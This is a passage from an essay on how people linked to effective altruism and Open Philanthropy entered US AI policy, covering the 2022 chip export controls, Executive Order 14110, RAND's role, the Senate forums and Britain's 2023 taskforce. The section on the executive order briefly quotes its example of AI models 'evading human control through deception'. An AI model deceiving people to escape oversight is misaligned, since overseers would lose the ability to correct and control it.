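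Bankman-Fried's money had caused trouble even while people still thought he had earned it honestly. Carrick Flynn, who in 2017 had urged readers to seek positions of influence, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, with pandemic prevention as a main theme. Protect Our Future, a political committee that Bankman-Fried largely financed, spent more than $10 million supporting him. By law it could not coordinate with him. The main Democratic committee for House races then spent about $1 million on Flynn too, and rival Democratic candidates protested jointly. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won the primary in May with about 37% of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18%, or roughly 13,000 votes, so Protect Our Future alone had spent more than $750 per vote.

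Flynn had never held office, so second place in a crowded field was a respectable result. But the source of the money became one of the main subjects of the campaign, which is unlikely to have helped him. An election is a harsher test than a fellowship because opponents have every reason to publicise a candidate's donors. A fellow's funding gets similar attention only when a journalist or a hostile senator takes an interest.

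### Inquiries, changed funding and hostile officials

In July 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies to ask whether outside organisations were paying staff who carried out President Biden's executive order on AI. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced the inquiry. Agencies had reported finishing every action due within 180 days while hiring only 150 people for AI work, and Cruz suspected that they had relied on borrowed staff.

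Cruz's letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), is directly linked to the criticism of Horizon by a footnote citing Politico's investigation. Cruz describes Moskovitz as paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments, and concludes from this that large AI companies were influencing policy from the inside. He asks for every borrowed employee's title, office and duties, and for a copy of the written agreement. The letter offers some evidence that officials had donors and former employers in the industry, but none that those donors or employers had dictated a decision.

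That September Cruz also asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises government, to explain its part in drafting the executive order and to identify staff who had worked with the government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). In November he turned to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that had begun within Flynn's old institute at Oxford. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* says he wanted the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups had broken the law by failing to register as foreign agents. FedScoop reported that his grounds included comments the centre had submitted on American AI policy and its testimony to a Senate forum. Both are routine for a think tank, which suggests that much ordinary work can look suspicious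 once a network has a bad reputation.

Journalists later obtained records about one of the officials concerned. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, then a White House official, hired Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given the think tank $97 million between 2019 and 2021. But the records also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so in this case the public was paying. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The article also reports that in 2025, four years after investing in Anthropic, the donor, Moskovitz, moved a stake worth about $500 million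 to charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Neither Cruz's letter to the National Science Foundation nor the *Examiner*'s account of Buchanan's hiring names anyone who lost a government post because of the funding. Much of the other evidence is bad press from both left and right. Gyauch-Lewis's New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) accused the movement of giving Silicon Valley's elite an excuse to hoard wealth. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulations that suited it, which is close to Raji's complaint but comes from the opposite end of politics.

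By September 2026 senior defence officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the ideology "dangerous". Such officials are unlikely to give a sensitive post to someone whose CV shows ties to the movement. However, the attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

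Working with Republicans has not ended the suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* quotes an accusation that the movement had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". People who already distrust a network can take even its attempts at balance as further evidence against it.

Horizon seems to have kept its access. The *Examiner*'s article on its fellows lists nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. In August 2026 Horizon was due to hold a three-day workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. According to the invitation circulated by Harvard University (2026), participants would meet AI policy specialists in the administration. Horizon's 2026 class is its largest so far. This suggests that offices still want the help, although outsiders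 can't tell how many have stopped asking for it.

The formula for the bet gives a rough idea of how much lost trust would matter. Suppose the network doubles a person's chance of being in the right office, from 0.10 to 0.20, but suspicion of the donor halves the chance of changing the result once there, from 0.20 to 0.10. The two effects cancel, and the donors' money has bought no extra influence. Horizon's continued placements are evidence only about the chance of being in the right office, because an office may be glad of a free expert on semiconductors and still discount what that expert says about extinction.

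## The October 2022 chip export controls as a test of early positioning

Before the first Horizon fellows arrived in Washington, several experts on AI and semiconductors had moved into the White House from a think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. They helped plan the export controls that the Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022, which stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, so the controls are a test of early positioning that predates the late-2022 surge.

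Three questions determine how far this case, or any other, supports the bet:

1. Was the person in place before the policy window opened?
2. Did the person take the post in order to influence policy on advanced AI?
3. Would the decision have been different if someone else had held the post?

If an official was already in government for some other reason, their case shows that experience is useful, but not that people should enter government because they worry about AI. Even an official who did enter for that reason may not have been influenced by 80,000 Hours, since people can reach the same conclusion without reading its guides.

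### What the controls did

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that work together in a data centre. The rule therefore covered chips that were both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that because the rule required both conditions, China could still buy powerful chips for single machines such as games consoles. Sellers could apply for a licence, but the Commerce Department would presume refusal, so the rule was a ban in practice. The American company Nvidia then made an estimated 95% of AI chip sales in China.

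By itself, a ban on finished chips would have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to improve. The rule tried to prevent this in three other ways:

- Factories outside China could no longer make advanced AI chips to Chinese designs.
- American companies could no longer sell China equipment for making the most advanced processors, and Americans needed a licence to help run or repair the most advanced production lines.
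- American companies could no longer supply the components from which China might build such equipment itself.

The Commerce Department could restrict a factory in Taiwan under the foreign direct product rule, which gives the United States jurisdiction over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, point out that every chip factory uses at least some American equipment, so the rule covered every advanced AI chip in the world. They also note that the United States had long banned exports to China of anything designed for weapons. The October 2022 controls were new in restricting ordinary commercial products because China's armed forces might benefit from them.

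In 2015 the Obama administration tried a narrower ban, stopping Intel from selling its best chips to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. By 2022 officials had concluded that they could not keep chips from the Chinese military while selling them to Chinese companies.

### A think tank as a route into the White House

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in early 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser, who later wrote about preparing for "AI crunch time", investigated the grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation expected demands for government action to become more frequent as AI improved, and wanted officials to have good advice by then. CSET's goals included preparing its staff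 and students for "key roles within the policy community". This was a form of early positioning in which people waited at a think tank instead of in a junior agency post. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million, slightly more than the Washington Examiner's figure.

Jason Matheny, the first director, gave CSET a standing that new organisations normally lack. He had run IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy asked people in defence and intelligence about his reputation, and it warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in 2021, but the foundation gave CSET another $38.9 million that August.

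CSET's researchers soon took up chips. In April 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, the early advocate of government careers, published a proposal titled *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They pointed out that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled more than 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, while China produced about 2%. If the three countries refused to sell their advanced equipment, China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity, weighted by quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

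The 2022 rule followed this proposal only in part. Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, because a ban would send customers to Chinese factories. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* likewise recommended barring advanced equipment but placing only targeted controls on chips. Khan and Flynn proposed a stricter equipment limit than the eventual rule. They would have refused licences for machines that could print transistors of 45 nanometres or less, whereas the 2022 limit for processors was about 16 nanometres. They also expected Japan and the Netherlands to act with the United States, which instead acted first.

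After Joe Biden won the 2020 election, Matheny became a deputy assistant to the president, responsible for technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, took charge of technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Khan and Ben Buchanan also joined the administration, as did Chris McGuire, a State Department official who had directed research for the AI commission.

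These people were therefore in place well before the decision, and most of them had got there quickly. Only two years passed between CSET's opening and Biden's inauguration. Someone who had taken a junior civil service job in 2019 would probably still have been junior in 2021. But the faster route depended on an election, and if Biden had lost, the researchers might have spent the next four years still doing research outside government.

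### Why they took the posts

Matheny's career is better evidence for the reasoning behind the career advice than for the advice itself. He entered government long before AI was a popular subject, and Open Philanthropy described him as unusually attentive to risks from new technologies and as sharing its interest in doing as much good as possible. His career cannot show that the advice worked, because he had been director of IARPA since 2015, and 80,000 Hours published its guide in 2017. He later led the RAND Corporation.

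The motives of the others are harder to establish. Chhabra had worked at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, which welcomed him back as a speaker a week before the announcement (Brookings 2022). By September 2025 he was working for Anthropic, and he discussed the controls that month in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that language models had been a big focus in 2022, but that officials had talked more about nuclear modelling and weapons design because people found those easier to understand. He evidently took rapid progress in AI seriously before ChatGPT, but he justified the controls by the danger that China would use AI against the United States, which is a different worry from developers losing control of their own systems.

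Alan Estevez, who headed the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, had no evident connection to effective altruism. He had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo recruited him because he viewed exports from a national security perspective.

| Official | Earlier career | Evidence about motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matheny | IARPA, then CSET | concerned about risks from technology, but senior before the advice existed |
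| Chhabra | Brookings, then CSET | expected rapid AI progress and feared China's use of it |
| Khan | CSET | wrote with Flynn, mainly about weapons, surveillance and China |
| McGuire | State Department, then the AI commission | no known link to the advice |
| Estevez | Defense Department | wanted to preserve a military advantage |

Flynn, whose reasons for recommending government careers are the best documented, ran for Congress instead of joining the administration. Without statements from Khan or Buchanan about why they chose this work, we cannot tell whether anyone on the team joined because of the career advice.

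### Two years of argument inside the administration

Officials began work on equipment controls during Biden's transition, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (2026), based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, gives a similar account. In the summer of 2021, a cabinet-level committee approved a strategy paper from the NSC's technology team. McGuire, Chhabra and NSC economists looked for points in the supply chain where controls would work and for the legal powers to impose them. A first plan was ready by the end of the year.

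During this work the team added a ban on selling AI chips to all of China, which CSET had not publicly recommended. The team believed that AI systems' abilities rose steeply with the computing power used to train them, so a small restriction early would have a large effect later. Few people in government could have made that argument in 2021. The team also had informal contacts at the leading AI companies, which helped it judge the risks.

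The Treasury resisted the controls because it thought that China would catch up anyway and that the United States would have more leverage, including in talks about AI, if Chinese companies kept depending on American technology. Raimondo leaned toward the Treasury's view, while the Defense, State and Energy departments sided with the NSC. According to the Carnegie study, one NSC official called the lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers a "scorched-earth campaign". Biden eventually agreed with the NSC but asked for narrow controls. The Wire China dates his approval to early 2022.

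The administration then waited, partly because talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises, firing missiles into the surrounding waters. One official told Carnegie that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response but that the exercises had made the need for speed clearer. Nvidia was also about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip. On 26 August the administration privately told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H100 to China, and the full rule followed six weeks later.

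Kingdon's theory fits these events well. Researchers had spent two years making the idea familiar, an election brought some of them into office, and the crisis over Taiwan ended the last hesitation about a plan that had been ready for about ten months. The window opened because of China, and public attention to AI had almost nothing to do with it. The people who used the window had prepared an AI policy that also served as China policy.

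Both accounts rely heavily on participants, and the Carnegie study warns of possible "self-aggrandizements". Chhabra and McGuire are among the people it thanks for their help. But Treasury officials interviewed for the study confirmed that the departments disagreed and that the NSC's technology team led the other side, and they had no reason to invent this.

### Would other officials have written the same rule?

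The controls had many sources outside CSET. In 2019 the first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. This achieved little, because suppliers said that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. So in 2020 the administration applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which stopped Taiwan's largest chipmaker from supplying it. It also restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez describes a "continuity of action" from Trump to Biden.

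Other people in Washington were discussing equipment controls at the same time as CSET. Layton's *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (2020) already sorted the participants into those who wanted no restrictions, those who wanted a balance and those who wanted to separate the two countries' technology industries. *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called for a new approach to advanced technology exports in the same month as Khan and Flynn's proposal. CNAS also received money from Open Philanthropy, however, which makes it a less independent example.

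Three weeks after the announcement, Estevez described the rule as "business as usual" and as part of a China policy review he had announced in July, according to CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The controls cannot have originated in his review, because the NSC's plan was several months older. But the review suggests that the bureau would have done something about Chinese semiconductors in 2022 even without that plan.

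How likely each part of the controls would have been without the CSET alumni depends on how much of it already existed. The last column of the table is a rough judgment.

| Part of the rule | What came before | Likely without the CSET alumni? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Trump's measures against SMIC, pressure on the Dutch, and several think-tank proposals | yes, though perhaps later or weaker |
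| Jurisdiction over foreign-made goods | the 2020 measures against Huawei | yes |
| Licences for Americans who help Chinese chipmakers | existing powers to stop Americans from helping weapons programmes | unclear |
| A ban on AI chips for the whole of China | the 2015 ban, for military centres only | doubtful |

The chip ban is the best candidate for a case where people who entered government early changed the outcome. It surprised Doug O'Laughlin, president of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, and went beyond what the think tanks had asked for. The Treasury and the Commerce Department would probably have chosen milder controls without pressure from the White House. When officials revised the controls in 2023, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip almost as good as one they were about to ban, and the other departments refused.

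But a strong push could have come from outside CSET. Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China, and the Pentagon was worried about the Chinese military. The government could also find a technically informed advocate without a donor's help, as it did with McGuire, who came from the State Department. The CSET alumni were probably harder to replace as a group than as individuals. If one of them had stayed at Georgetown, the rest could have carried on, but without any of them the White House would have had fewer people who could explain to the president why AI chips mattered more than other chips.

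They may also have affected the timing of the rule. If another team had issued the same rule a year later, Chinese companies could have spent that year buying as many H100s as Nvidia could supply.

These officials were in place beforehand, and they probably made the chip ban earlier or stricter than it would otherwise have been. This supports the idea of preparing people and proposals before a window opens. It is weaker support for the advice to seek a government career because of AI risk, since the one official known to have had that concern did not need the advice.

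### Did the controls make advanced AI safer?

When Open Philanthropy funded CSET, it warned that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that "single-minded pursuit" of it could make AI accidents and arms races much worse. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as semiconductors and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". CSET alumni had therefore helped carry out a policy whose stated aim was close to the one CSET's funder had warned against. Flynn had also wanted governments to avoid arms races.

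People who worry about advanced AI can still defend the controls. If an American developer needs twelve months to make a dangerous system safe and is only six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, it will lose its lead if it stops to do the work. With an eighteen-month lead, it can stop and still be six months ahead when it resumes. Chhabra argued that without the controls the two countries would be in "a much tighter race". Khan and Flynn also argued that a China dependent on imported chips would have to accept conditions on how it used them.

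The example fails if the leader uses its extra year to build something more powerful, which commercial rivalry at home gives it strong reason to do. It also fails if the export controls do not create the extra year. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the controls with CoCom, the Cold War system by which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained important technologies.

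The 2022 rule had gaps from the start. It restricted only chips that met thresholds for both computing performance and data transfer speed, so Nvidia could sell China a version of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Commerce Department banned that version a year later. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without the most advanced chipmaking machines. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes these failures but still credits the officials with seeing AI's importance before ChatGPT made it obvious.

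Estevez defended the results in an interview with The Wire China, saying that China still could not make comparable chips, partly because it lacked the equipment, and had to link together weaker ones, which was more expensive and used more power. He argued that the controls did not provoke China into seeking self-sufficiency, since its government had announced that goal in 2015. He said they were meant to slow China down while American companies kept advancing, and would become pointless once China could make equally good chips. The second Trump administration has since relaxed some of the controls, which makes their long-term effect even harder to judge.

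The effect on cooperation matters at least as much to people who fear an arms race. NSC officials knew the controls would damage relations with China and thought slowing its progress was worth that damage. If the damage made an agreement on dangerous AI less likely, a longer American lead might not make up for it. Relations did recover enough for Biden and Xi Jinping to agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a real commitment, but it didn't limit how powerful an AI system either country could build.

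## What early entrants did in Washington and London in 2023

Public attention drove most of what governments did about AI in 2023, though it had almost nothing to do with the chip controls of the year before. In October 2023 President Biden signed a long executive order on AI. The US Senate held nine closed meetings to prepare for legislation, and Britain hosted an international summit and set up an institute to test AI models. People who had worked on AI policy before ChatGPT took part in all of these. The same three questions about timing, motive and counterfactual influence apply to these people and to the officials behind the chip controls.

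### What the executive order required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), dated 30 October, sets out eight principles, which range from safety and competition to workers' rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Section 4, on safety and security, deals with what the order calls dual-use foundation models. These are models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

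- making it much easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems automatically, so as to allow powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception

A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. The third example is close to the fear that led people like Flynn and Muehlhauser to recommend careers in government. The section was also far more specific than the earlier federal documents Schiff had studied.

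The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what their safety tests had found. Since nobody can test a model before it exists, the order used the amount of computation as a rough substitute for danger. Until the department wrote better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report any data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. Running at full speed, such a centre would reach the main threshold in

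10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about twelve days. A calculation quoted in a forum post, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, put a training run of that size at about 28 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, costing around $50 million. That assumes the chips work at their theoretical maximum. If they manage 40% of it, which is more realistic, the run takes 70 million chip-hours and costs $125 million. The threshold that EU negotiators agreed that December was a tenth as high.

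Companies had to tell the government about very powerful models but did not need anyone's approval to train or release them. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, and the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warned that courts might reject this use of it. The reports went to the same Commerce Department bureau that had issued the chip controls, which lacked the resources to coordinate a response to them. The computing threshold for reporting was also becoming outdated. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, quoted in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, thought in 2024 that it had been proposed in "good faith" but that developers were already doing more with less computation. President Trump revoked the order within hours of returning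 to office in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Ben Buchanan and the other people behind the order

Ben Buchanan is the clearest example of early positioning among the officials who worked on the order. Gregory Allen, who interviewed him for CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), recalled meeting him in about 2016, "before it was cool" to work on AI policy. Buchanan was then writing a paper, "Machine Learning for Policymakers". He moved from CSET to the White House in 2021 and became its special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to Haddad (2024), so he joined the government almost two years before ChatGPT's release and held the central job by the time the order was being drafted.

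Ben Buchanan's motive is clearer than those of most of his colleagues. He explained in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he was studying cyber operations when, in about 2015, he decided that AI raised bigger questions. Between 2018 and 2020, research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power, convinced him that AI would matter a great deal for international affairs. He still could not prove this when he joined the White House. His path fits the advice to enter government before the subject is popular well, but he was motivated mostly by national security and competition with China, and he had started working on AI before 80,000 Hours published its guide.

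It is harder to say what he changed. The order's computing threshold fits his thinking. In another interview, ChinaTalk's host credited him with popularising the "AI triad", the idea that the three inputs to AI are data, algorithms and computing power, which is the easiest of the three for an official to count. But researchers were already measuring models by computing power, and another adviser could have taken the same measure from the scaling-law papers.

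Buchanan stressed process more than ideas. He said that he and others had worked out the theory of computing power in 2019 and 2020, and that most of the effort went into getting agencies to act on it. Someone in a meeting once complimented "Professor Buchanan" on his theory and reminded him that the people in the room were dealing with practice. His account supports spending some time in government before the busy period starts. He also thought that officials who understood the technology had an unusual advantage because few others did.

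Smaller decisions are easier to attribute to him. In 2023 he pressed for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to find software flaws with AI, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then ran. He also made hiring a priority after moving to the domestic side of the White House. He estimated that agencies hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024, though the administration would have hired some of them anyway to carry out its executive order on AI.

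Other people have equally strong claims to credit for the order as a whole. In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office and showed Biden what ChatGPT could do. They had it explain an obscure legal case for a first grader and turn the case into a song. According to TIME's profile *Arati Prabhakar*, the order "might not have happened" without her. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, gave a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT "had stunned the world" and made the need for action obvious. Prabhakar had run DARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology long before, and she joined the White House in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out. She was an early entrant and very senior in technology policy, but she had not built her career around AI risk.

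Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the government-wide effort that produced voluntary promises by AI companies about safety and testing, and then the order. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* describes a career spent mostly on general domestic policy, including as President Clinton's chief domestic policy adviser. Politico nonetheless called him Biden's "AI Whisperer". Reed's authority came from decades of working for presidents, experience that neither Buchanan nor any 2018 graduate could have matched.

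Biden also took a strong interest. His cabinet and his science advisory council each discussed AI at two meetings, according to Fortune (2023). A half-hour session to review the order's final text ran to 70 minutes, in the same week as a mass shooting in Maine and during the war between Israel and Hamas. Reed told reporters that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". According to an NBC News report relayed by TheBlaze, Barack Obama discussed AI with Biden in June and then advised the chief of staff, the national security adviser and Reed on the order. Given this interest, Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI in 2023, whoever held Buchanan's job.

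Much of the order's content came from early entrants with quite different worries. Buchanan told CSIS that the order made the vision of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* more concrete, and he credited the *Blueprint* to the sociologist Alondra Nelson and her team in the White House science office. They had been working on discrimination, privacy and automated decisions before ChatGPT. Their document was ready when the policy window opened, and the order's passages on hiring, housing and health care reflect its concerns. This supports Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready, and it is as good an example of early positioning as anything that people worried about extinction achieved that year.

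The order was the longest ever written, according to Pirate Wires, which cites Brookings. A document that long has many authors, so it is easier to judge whether any one person's involvement changed a single part than the whole. For the reporting duty in section 4, the best evidence points to influence from outside the government.

### What RAND contributed

Jason Matheny, who had brought Buchanan into the White House, left in June 2022 to run the RAND Corporation. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny at the White House, also moved to RAND. Both were outside government when ChatGPT appeared, though they knew many of the people inside it.

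Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for work on biosecurity, according to Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. On 19 April Alstott emailed members of a rival policy network a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and told them that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen it. He asked them not to post it on the public internet, which RAND said was because the plan was unfinished. Alstott also stressed that it was not a RAND report.

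The two men also made their case in public. Matheny recommended licensing in the Washington Post and in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to the House Science Committee on 22 June. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. Senator Mitt Romney said the evidence he heard, including Alstott's, "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

RAND has described its part in the order in different ways. In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week, the Washington Examiner reported. Politico published a fuller account that December. According to Senator Ted Cruz's summary of it in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly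 involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, providing initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Matheny was talking about RAND's analyses, while the spokesperson was talking about Matheny personally, and the head of a large organisation can easily claim credit for colleagues' work. The remaining disagreement is over whether RAND staff wrote recommendations or draft text. Even by RAND's account, the White House asked for or accepted RAND's advice on the order before the public knew its contents.

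Cruz, who opposed the order as a step towards censorship, also argued that it contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony. The match is weaker evidence than he supposed, because the White House had been working on the text for months by the time Alstott testified. Alstott may have been telling senators what he had already told the White House, or what he had learned it was likely to do. Two people who had worked together for a year may also have agreed on what the order should contain.

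The order did not require a licence to build advanced AI, the policy RAND's experts had promoted most openly in the spring. Experts who spoke to TIME after its release thought that the president had reached the limit of his powers and that stronger rules would need an act of Congress. No matter how good its contacts were, RAND could only get measures into the order that a president can take without Congress.

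Without RAND, the order would still have dealt with safety. Companies had promised in July to test their models, and requiring them to report the results was a natural next step. Buchanan was already in the White House and shared RAND's view of computing power. RAND probably affected the wording of section 4, and perhaps how much it required of developers, because finished text is useful to an office working against a deadline. Nobody has published the drafts, so it isn't possible to check which sentences would have been different without RAND.

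The case supports the premise that officials turn to people they already know. Matheny and Alstott had served in the White House, and their former colleagues were still there. The case also shows that someone can use career capital from government after leaving it. But Matheny had been senior since 2015, and Alstott had joined and left the White House within the Biden administration's first two and a half years. Neither had spent a decade climbing the civil service as the career guides described.

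### The Senate's closed forums

On 21 June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, launched his SAFE Innovation Framework for AI in a speech quoted by 80,000 Hours, saying "we cannot be ostriches". He invited technology executives, researchers and advocates to nine AI Insight Forums between September and December, rather than relying on ordinary committee hearings. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young helped him run the forums, which were closed to journalists and the public.

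Photographs from the first one show at least two Horizon fellows in the room, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, according to Bordelon. For early positioning, when the fellows applied and what they did matter more than who paid them, which was what Politico's critics asked. Open Philanthropy said in a recruitment document last updated in August 2022 that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it did not expect any particular worldview. The programme was therefore looking for people before ChatGPT, and some of them probably applied because they worried about advanced AI. They were a few months early, which was long enough to get a place in a senator's office but too short to reach a senior position.

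The offices described their fellows' work in modest terms. Heinrich's spokesperson said that his fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the senator's licensing plan. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow permanently, but that person had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidised chip factories and research. The offices were answering a reporter's questions about conflicts of interest, so they had good reason to play down the fellows' influence. But Open Philanthropy, which as a funder had reason to exaggerate, had promised on its website that fellows would be "drafting legislation".

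In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues published a roadmap, a list of subjects on which committees might legislate. Kak and Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry. In their view, an aide who helped the forums run smoothly was helping to delay a law. That may be too harsh, since there is little sign that the Senate would have agreed on a bill without the forums. But Congress did not pass a comprehensive AI law that year or the next.

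Licensing is the most instructive failure. Alstott had circulated a detailed proposal in April. The head of RAND and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported licensing, as did Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who put it in a legislative framework. At least one of the offices involved had a specialist adviser, and AI was getting as much attention as it ever had. If the only thing missing had been people or proposals, licensing should have made more progress than it did.

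The proposal lacked agreement. Raji and Venkatasubramanian thought it would entrench the largest companies. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners". Some members of Congress wanted no new rules at all. Venkatasubramanian described a feeling on Capitol Hill that "we get one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention, which gave people who wanted different things little reason to compromise.

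A well-placed aide can help overcome disagreement, but how much depends on how close the vote is. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Suppose 20 senators are undecided, each with a 50% chance of supporting a bill, and a good aide raises one senator's chance to 90%. These numbers are illustrative and assume that senators decide independently.

| Firm supporters | Undecided votes needed | Chance of 60 votes without the aide | Chance with the aide |
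| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 25 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 58.8% | 65.9% |

The aide adds seven percentage points when the Senate is nearly ready to act, which is a lot for one person, but one point or nothing when it is far from agreement. Real senators follow each other and their party leaders, so an aide to a committee chair or to Schumer himself could have had more effect than the table shows. Aides can also do useful work that doesn't require a majority, such as choosing witnesses or persuading an office to drop a badly drafted clause, but this work leaves little evidence.

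The fellows were in place in 2023, and some of them probably came because of advanced AI. There is almost no evidence that they changed a decision that year, and there was no decision to change on the largest question.

### Who built the British institute

Britain was making AI policy before ChatGPT. AI featured in the government's 2017 industrial strategy and had its own national strategy in 2021 (Seger 2024, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*). A white paper in March 2023 promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Within months, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had turned to the dangers of the most advanced systems. The government created a taskforce on these systems, put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge in June, and announced an AI safety summit in Britain for the autumn.

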